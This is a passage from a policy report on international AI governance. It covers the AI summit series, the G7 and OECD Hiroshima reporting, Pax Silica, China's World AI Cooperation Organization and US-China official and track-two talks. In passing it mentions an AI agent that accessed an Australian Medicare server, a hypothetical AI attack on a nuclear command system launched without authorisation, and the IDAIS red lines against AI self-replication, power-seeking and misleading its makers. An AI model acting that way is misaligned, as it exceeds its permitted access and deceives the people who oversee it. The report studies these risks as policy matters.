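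The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. An agent that reads files on an Australian health server falls well below that level of harm.

The pledges had more effect once governments with legal power took them up. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits, and California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The summit gave legislators a practice that leading companies had already accepted, which is easier to write into law than a new one.

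### Strengths and weaknesses of the summits

The early and later summits were such different meetings that the five questions need two columns.

| Question | Bletchley Park and Seoul | Paris and New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the room? | Fewer than 30 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Many more countries, with thousands of other participants |
| How candid could they be? | Small round tables; the Bletchley summary rarely named speakers | Mostly public speeches; closed talks at side events |
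| What expertise did they have? | Frontier developers and safety researchers | A wider range, with less time for frontier AI |
| What came out? | Declarations, company pledges, a scientific report, plans for a network | Two non-binding statements and investment pledges |
| What followed? | Report and network continue; companies partly kept their pledges | New hosts until 2028; little public checking of promises |

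The participation of companies has been the summits' greatest strength. Velasco points out that governments meeting alone could not have produced the Seoul pledges, because only the companies could make them. The presence of presidents and prime ministers also gave company chiefs a reason to attend with something to announce.

China's signature at Bletchley was also valuable because it showed that Beijing and Washington could agree on a description of the danger when few other forums had both of them discussing frontier AI. The hosts made little use of this. They kept China out of the testing talks, and it did not sign in Seoul. China and the United States did not endorse the same summit text again until New Delhi, and that text committed them to very little.

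Countries and campaigners who are not close to the host have no right to attend, and those who are invited may still have little say. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) find in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society and academics have had only a limited part throughout the series, although the hosts often speak of including everyone.

The summits' worst weakness is follow-up. The Seoul ministers set themselves a task for Paris, but the French hosts had different priorities, and nobody was responsible for checking what had happened to it. In 2026 Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* announced that the non-profit would start tracking the promises made at each summit, which a secretariat would normally have done from the beginning.

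### Geneva in 2027 and the case for a secretariat

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Dialogue. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI. Oweke had seen early signs that the summit would return to safety and security, but on this plan safety would get about half the attention, which is still more than it got in New Delhi.

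Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory near Geneva until 2025, will lead the preparations. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out any influence by sponsors on the agenda, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In July, a minister told the UN Dialogue that Switzerland also wants to stress participation by developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). If the Geneva summit has a long guest list and still gives serious time to frontier safety, that will be further evidence that hosts set the agenda.

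The 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues contains the fullest plan for repairing the series. They propose a small permanent staff to work alongside each host's team, technical meetings between summits, and a "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together. They would also split the summit into a track on advanced AI, run by a core group of countries, and a track on AI in the public interest, open to a wider set of countries.

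The memo suggests a core group of fifteen countries and the EU. The list includes China and the Netherlands, so it covers more of the governments that matter for frontier AI than the G7 does, but it has no country from Africa or Latin America. The core group would also choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI, so other countries could discuss the benefits of AI but would have no say on its gravest risks. That could be acceptable for a group that moves first, if other countries see its drafts in time to change them. The memo recommends regular contact with the UN, which could serve this purpose, but sharing information would not give those countries a right to comment.

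The paper, whose writers include Bengio and a Google DeepMind employee, acknowledges that a secretariat has a drawback. Leaders have put effort into the summits partly because they could shape them, and a government with less freedom to do so might not bother to host. Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still had an improvised secretariat and that hosts still set the agendas, and it renewed the proposals.

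Neither of the Swiss announcements of August 2026 mentions a permanent secretariat. A troika of India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts of the 2026, 2027 and 2028 summits, would be easier to set up because it needs no new institution. The three could start planning together at any time, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the Swiss president looks forward to working with the Emirates.

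## The G7, the OECD and the rival blocs

Each AI summit has a new host, which can drop the previous host's plans. The G7 and the OECD keep roughly the same members from year to year, and the OECD has a permanent staff in Paris that can continue the work between ministerial meetings. More recently, the United States started a group called Pax Silica, and China started the World AI Cooperation Organization.

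### The case for a small group of similar states

Seven governments can agree on a text quickly because each has only six others to satisfy. If their laws and political values are similar, they also spend less time arguing over what a word like "accountability" requires. In the simple model of joint action, a state's contribution is more likely to decide the outcome in a small group, so the state has more reason to do its part.

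The Trump administration accepts a version of this case. Its AI plan of July 2025 supports "likeminded nations working together", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top official for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that coordinating with other countries on cyber security, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure might have benefits. The administration had not yet decided how to do it.

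But the same plan criticized many joint efforts for producing vague "codes of conduct", though it did not name the G7's code, the group's main product on AI. Even in a group this small, an election can change the values that members share.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit it hosted in May 2023. By December the G7's ministers had adopted guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on AI systems, helping people recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards.

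Seven months is very fast for an international text. The UN's cyber experts agreed on their norms eleven years after their first meeting. However, they were writing rules for their own governments, which is harder than asking companies to behave responsibly.

The G7 then arranged for somebody to follow up, which the AI summits have mostly failed to do. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers promised to monitor how companies applied the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they asked the OECD to find a way of doing so. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

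The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how a company:

- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages risks and keeps its information secure
- tells users what its systems can and cannot do
- organises responsibility and handles incidents
- marks AI-generated content
- invests in safety research
- spreads the benefits of AI

Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes whatever companies send. It received 19 reports in the first round and had published 60 by 19 November 2026, 35 of them that year. Many are repeat reports, so the 60 come from about 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years. The published reports include none from Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

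These totals are weak evidence about frontier AI, because the reporting organisations include a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. But they suggest that a government can recruit companies in its own country. Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan, which had started the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, ten French organisations reported.

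### What the companies reported

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some companies described their general policies, while others mixed these with details of particular models, which made the answers hard to compare.

Many questions covered only whether a company did something. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to say they had policies, without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some leading developers, which could have answered in the most detail, referred readers to their published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice.

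Bogen and colleagues also found that writing a report can help a company spot gaps and settle who is responsible for what, and that business customers can use the reports to question suppliers. The researchers are broadly sympathetic to the process, and one of them, Cameron Kerry, had defended small groups against the UN in 2024, which makes their criticisms more convincing.

Nobody at the OECD checks whether the answers to its questionnaire are true. The one OpenAI completed in April 2025 had a section on incident management, but in 2026 the company still mishandled its warning about the Medicare breach.

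On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire at a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. It is simpler for small firms and takes account of AI agents. It also distinguishes between companies that build models, those that build applications on top of them, and those that only use AI, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. This should make the reports easier to compare, but the OECD still publishes them without checking them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. By 19 November only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's list.

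G7 leaders met at Évian in France less than three weeks after the launch. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce joined them for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the lunch unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima Process.

Leaders often leave technical work to ministers, so the omission doesn't mean that the G7 has dropped the process, but it wasted an opportunity to press Meta and Mistral for their reports. Meta had never filed one, and Mistral had pledged one that still had not appeared by November. Both companies were meeting with the seven heads of government, whose public request would have been awkward to refuse.

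### How the OECD's principles spread

The OECD's older work on AI has spread more widely. In May 2019 its members and six other countries adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and work securely and safely. The people and organisations behind a system should be accountable for it.

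A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Indonesia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. This is the clearest case of a text written mainly by rich countries winning acceptance well beyond them. The EU later based its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

But conditions in 2019 were unusually favourable. Governments had no rival text to defend, and the principles were so general that endorsing them committed China and the United States to almost nothing. A precise rule about when a developer must stop training a model would meet much more resistance. The G20 also leaves out most of the world's countries, including nearly all the small ones.

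Technical definitions might spread more easily. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is called a hazard.

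The wording matters in cases like the Medicare breach, where the agent apparently reached no personal data, so one official might record an incident and another a hazard. Even so, governments already had a usable draft when Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition in September 2026. Experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised discussed how to get more governments to adopt the OECD's categories.

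### The Global Partnership on AI

A small group of like-minded states can still fail to get much done. Canada and France promoted the Global Partnership on AI, which started in 2020 and had 29 members in 2023. Some of its supporters had hoped for an AI version of the UN's climate science panel. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, gives a rather frustrated inside account of what happened instead. Joanna Bryson was one of the partnership's first experts.

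The first Trump administration insisted that the partnership apply existing principles and not develop "high-level AI norms or policy". The steering committee read this so broadly that for at least three years it did not let the experts study how to govern AI. The experts chose their own projects, often without knowing what governments needed, and at the first two annual meetings they mostly sat in the audience. At the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, members spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one government to let another democracy join.

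In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged with the OECD's work on AI. The merger gave it a stronger staff and brought a few countries from outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, into the discussions. Singapore and South Korea chaired its council in New Delhi in February 2026 and described its mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles" (OECD, *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs*, 2026).

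### Pax Silica

The G7 and the OECD mostly work on how companies should behave. Pax Silica is about what companies need to build AI, such as minerals, energy, chips and factories. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025. After the second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU, and by August 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

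The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promises business opportunities and better coordination among "trusted allies and partners". At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI policy, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

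In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It later invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million for a single award. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

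The experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened questioned what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions. Many signatories did want assurance about access to American frontier models, and this had become more pressing after the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Securing chips through a supply-chain agreement is of limited use to a country that then loses access to the model it planned to run on them.

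Pax Silica has also developed an inner circle. On 15 November 2026, officials from ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, and proposed five working groups. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the countries as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

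The Netherlands did not sign, despite ASML's hold on chip-making machines, and neither did the EU. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains badly in this group because it has no coherent industrial policy for chips. If so, even a state that controls a vital part of the supply chain may have little influence over the group's terms.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

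China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. Twenty-nine countries signed the organization's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but no Western country. Eight more had signed by the end of the month, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, when China became the first country to ratify the agreement, Xinhua put the number of founding members at 38.

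Unlike Pax Silica, the China-backed organisation rests on a formal agreement that members ratify. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Beijing wants it to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

China offers members training, technology and a say in the rules. It plans about 5,000 training places, through centres linked to groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Its companies also supply strong open-weight models that cost much less to run than the leading American ones. Asia Times argues that countries used to following AI rules written by others have good reason to accept an invitation to help write them, even if it comes from Beijing.

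But a government doesn't have to join the organisation to download a Chinese model. Experts at the meeting Tanner and colleagues describe thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models than through diplomatic commitments, and saw the organisation as largely for show. They also noted how few African countries had joined. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 founders, less than a fifth of the continent's states.

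The organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Until it settles them, nobody can tell how much say the smaller members will have.

Membership could become more valuable if Chinese models become harder to get. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing restricted downloads, members would probably ask it for the same assurance that Pax Silica's signatories want from Washington.

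### What the clubs have produced

The next table puts the five questions to the older clubs and the two newer blocs.

| Question | G7 and OECD | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room? | Mostly rich democracies; AI executives at Évian | 25 signatories by August 2026; ten in the inner circle | 38 founding members; no Western country among the first 29 |
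| How candid can they be? | Leaders and ministers can talk in private; company reports are public | Officials can talk in private | Too new to judge |
| What expertise do they have? | OECD staff and most leading American developers | Governments and companies that control key parts of the chip supply chain | China's officials and AI industry |
| What came out? | Principles, a code of conduct, a questionnaire | Non-binding declarations and a planned fund | A founding agreement and plans for training |
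| What followed? | G20 endorsement; 60 unverified company reports | Growing membership; unclear spending | Ratification by China; little else so far |

The older clubs have the better record, but they have had much longer to build it.

### Outsiders, absent powers and hardening blocs

Critics of clubs say outsiders end up living with rules they did not write. This complaint is behind the UN's count of 118 countries that had joined none of seven leading AI initiatives. Clubs usually respond by inviting guests. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at Évian, and 57 countries have joined a Friends Group that supports the Hiroshima Process.

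Guests and friends mostly join after the members have chosen the subject, and often after they have written the text. To report in the first round, a company also had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or had formally adopted the OECD's principles. China met none of these conditions, so a Chinese developer could not have reported. The OECD did better at including outsiders in 2019, when six non-members adopted the principles alongside its members. Letting any state comment on a draft would go further, without having to give every state a veto.

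An absent power is harder to make up for. The G7's code does not cover Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and the World AI Cooperation Organization has no authority over OpenAI, so neither side can set limits on frontier AI that bind the other's companies. A larger body may later adopt a club's text, as the G20 did, but this worked when the text was general and China had no organisation of its own to promote. Washington would now probably distrust any draft that came from China.

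Some experts in Tanner and colleagues' account feared that the two newer groups would harden the split in AI governance between an American and a Chinese camp. Both groups are still admitting members, and some countries deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed China's agreement in July. Within about a month, Brazil was both a guest of the G7 and a founder of the Chinese-led organisation. Several companies also combine American and Chinese models, or switch to Chinese ones when American ones cost too much.

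Countries that belong to both groups can compare offers and carry ideas between them. This becomes harder if access to chips or models starts to depend on loyalty to one group. The San Francisco working group on technology security could move towards such a condition, since the declaration, which Kazakhstan did not sign, is partly about stopping unauthorised transfers of technology.

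## Direct talks between the United States and China, official and unofficial

An agreement on frontier AI that covers both OpenAI and Moonshot needs the consent of Washington and Beijing, because neither side's group of states can bind the other side's companies. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, let them lapse, and resumed them in 2026. Scientists and former officials from both countries have been meeting since before the official talks began.

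### Why two states can matter more than 191 others

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so together they could restrain most frontier development. They also face the danger that an AI system could interfere with one country's nuclear command network, whose leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) attributes this scenario to researchers in both countries.

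If an American AI system attacked China, only officials in Washington could find out whether somebody had ordered the attack, and only leaders in Beijing could decide not to retaliate. The other 191 UN members could do little in the minutes after the attack.

An American official could admit on a private line that the operation was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that investigators were still working out what happened. Two governments can also agree in advance which events to report and who will answer the phone.

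### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes mismatched delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

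The Americans had come to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, but the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The conversation drifted into politics and trade.

Accounts differ on what the meeting was about. MacCarthy and Schonander say it covered military uses of AI, while Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says it covered technological risks and global governance. A second round was due, but it never took place after Donald Trump returned to office.

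In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to both American and Chinese accounts, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that diplomats had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The United States had already adopted such a policy in 2022.

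Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement, although she sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They can do so without violating the statement, because a president could keep the final decision and still base it on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

### Beijing, May 2026

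A new AI model, Claude Mythos, revived the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

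Trump and Xi met in Beijing a month later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but did not repeat Bessent's description of the dialogue's purpose.

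The Fudan University article welcomes the emphasis on criminals and terrorists because both governments can accept them as a threat. It is warier of another of Bessent's remarks, that the United States would put American values into its best practices and "roll those out to the world".

By July the two governments had partly swapped roles. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China now wanted technical talks rather than political ones, while the United States had put its Treasury secretary in charge.

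### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first exchange on AI was a small part of trade talks in New York on 20 September, where Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

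Xi then visited the White House. American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, Kelly and colleagues note. Instead, the two governments published matching announcements a day apart, promising a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents.

The announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the Chinese announcement does not use it.

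Both have a larger gap because, as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent explained what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

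Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability".

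The military pledge became public a day later, when Bessent described it on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is much weaker because it would allow an air-defence system to shoot down a single aircraft on its own, which the first would forbid.

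Reports of the pledge rely on Bessent's account. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Meeting | Result | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
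| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Both governments; its focus on non-state actors, only American officials |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, in writing; the name "super intelligence", only the White House |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

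### Advice on how to run the talks

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a modest dialogue in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side having to make concessions. They suggested starting with three risks: AI help with cyber attacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could bring down critical infrastructure.

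The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. They would cover how to make open-source models more secure, but without pressure on China to restrict them. China relies on these models to spread its technology, so it would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

To avoid another Geneva, they want each delegation to combine senior officials, who can make decisions, with specialists who understand the models.

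Singer also rejects any "chips for safety" bargain and would begin with testing. He would let the two sides share how they organise red teams, but not the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data, nor specialised biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. He argues that American companies should advise their government on where to draw these lines, as long as officials remember that the companies have their own interests.

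Other experts wanted more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went too far for the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments announced a crisis channel, but without the red lines, the harder part of Triolo's proposal.

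The governments have followed the rest of the advice unevenly. They sent very senior people to New York, but the published accounts name trade and finance officials and no AI specialists. They also held the AI discussion inside trade talks, where it is easy to link safety to chips. The one advantage of this arrangement is that the trade talks have continued, reaching their eighth round, while the separate dialogue in Geneva stopped after one.

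Keeping chips off the agenda also removes the subject many people in China care about most. The Fudan University article calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. By that standard, the United States did badly in November, when its Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Singer would answer that China now has its own reasons to work on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his own company's.

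### The case against talking

Sceptics in Washington worry that China would use the talks to gather intelligence. An expert who explains how a test works may also reveal what the model can do and where its defences are weak. Singer's limits would reduce this risk but not remove it, since even a question can reveal what the side asking it is working on.

Each country is suspicious of the other. In 2026 the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers. American chips sold to Chinese buyers must pass through the United States for testing, a rule that has raised fears of tampering.

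Talks can also substitute for action. A government that leads in AI can keep building while its diplomats talk, and one that is behind can use the time to catch up. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails for fear of losing that lead. Neither remark suggests much willingness to slow down. But this objection is weaker against a modest technical exchange on testing, which does not require either country to slow down, than against a negotiation over limits.

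A more practical problem with the incident channel is that nobody may answer. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused calls on the existing military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If so, a hotline would be useless in a crisis that lasts minutes, unless both leaderships had already authorised a duty officer to say "we are looking into it".

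### Track two and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In track-two talks, participants can float an idea that an official could not. If it goes down badly, both governments can disown it.

The best-known series on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its founders include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua also helped start it. The group had met four times by July 2025.

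| Place and date | What participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | At least a third of AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment and red lines that outsiders can verify |

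The Beijing statement is the most specific. It lists five things no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyber attacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these. Scientists from both countries signed it two months before the official talks in Geneva stalled.

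Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", without which each country could use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen pledge are an example of this problem within one government.

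### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

Supporters of track two often cite the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings continued, and some participants later took government posts. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow and became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

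Washington and Moscow were then trying to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviets regarded as likely spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, which would require fewer inspections. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three of these detectors and two or three inspections a year.

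The offer failed. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had privately accepted two to four inspections, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither inspectors nor the scientists' detectors.

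The Pugwash scientists' idea reached the Soviet leader, but the treaty did not use it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm over radioactive fallout probably did more to bring the treaty about.

### Whether unofficial talks changed official positions on AI

The evidence is weaker for AI. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva, but do not say how. Even if the talks did help, the meeting produced little.

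Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals, though the timing of later events suggests they may have had some influence. The two governments announced their incident channel about two weeks after Jiang's call for a hotline appeared, and the Shenzhen pledge on human control came two months after that. But Bessent was already working on the channel before the summit, and experts had been proposing something similar for months.

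The New York Times reported that participants in the International Dialogues briefed senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting. A briefing shows that officials were willing to listen, but they may have already agreed with the advice or ignored it. To show influence, a researcher would need internal documents or testimony from officials who changed their minds, and governments rarely release such evidence until decades later.

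The five questions bring out how the official and unofficial talks differ.

| Question | Official talks | Track two |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room? | Presidents, ministers and officials | Scientists, former officials and security scholars |
| How candid can they be? | Private, but bound by instructions | Private and freer, though some participants have close ties to their governments |
| What expertise do they have? | Technical experts on one side in 2024; mostly trade officials in September 2026 | Leading AI scientists and security specialists |
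| What came out? | Parallel statements, a dialogue and a planned incident channel | Joint statements, red lines and detailed proposals |
| What followed? | Channel still under development in mid-November 2026 | Similar ideas in some official texts; no proof of influence |

### Countries outside the room

A deal between the United States and China excludes all other countries. The Center on International Cooperation describes the September agreement as narrow, and the agreement offers nothing to a country like Australia, whose Medicare breach involved an American company but no Chinese one. If the United States used the channel to warn China about an AI agent that attacks a common type of server, no rule would oblige either government to warn other countries that run the same servers.

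This is a reason to add a wider warning system, but not to give up the channel between the United States and China. Other countries also benefit if the two largest AI powers avoid an accidental war, and they lose no rights when those two agree to take each other's calls.

The objection is stronger when the two powers set terms for other countries. Quartz reported in July that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreigners' access to the best Chinese models. A joint decision to restrict such models might reduce misuse, but it would also take cheap AI away from poorer countries that had no part in the talks. The UN's Global Dialogue would be an obvious place to show those governments a draft first.

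Singer accepts that two countries cannot make AI safe alone, because some safeguards, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be in place everywhere. He expects the United States and China to lay the foundation for a global conversation, but other countries may not want to build on it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban and then opened it to every state. More than a hundred signed within months, but China refused because it saw the treaty as a way for the existing nuclear powers to protect their lead. It exploded its first atomic bomb the following year and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

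## Autonomous weapons, a single issue discussed in three forums

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban got their treaty by narrowing its subject, and governments have tried the same approach to AI in talks on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

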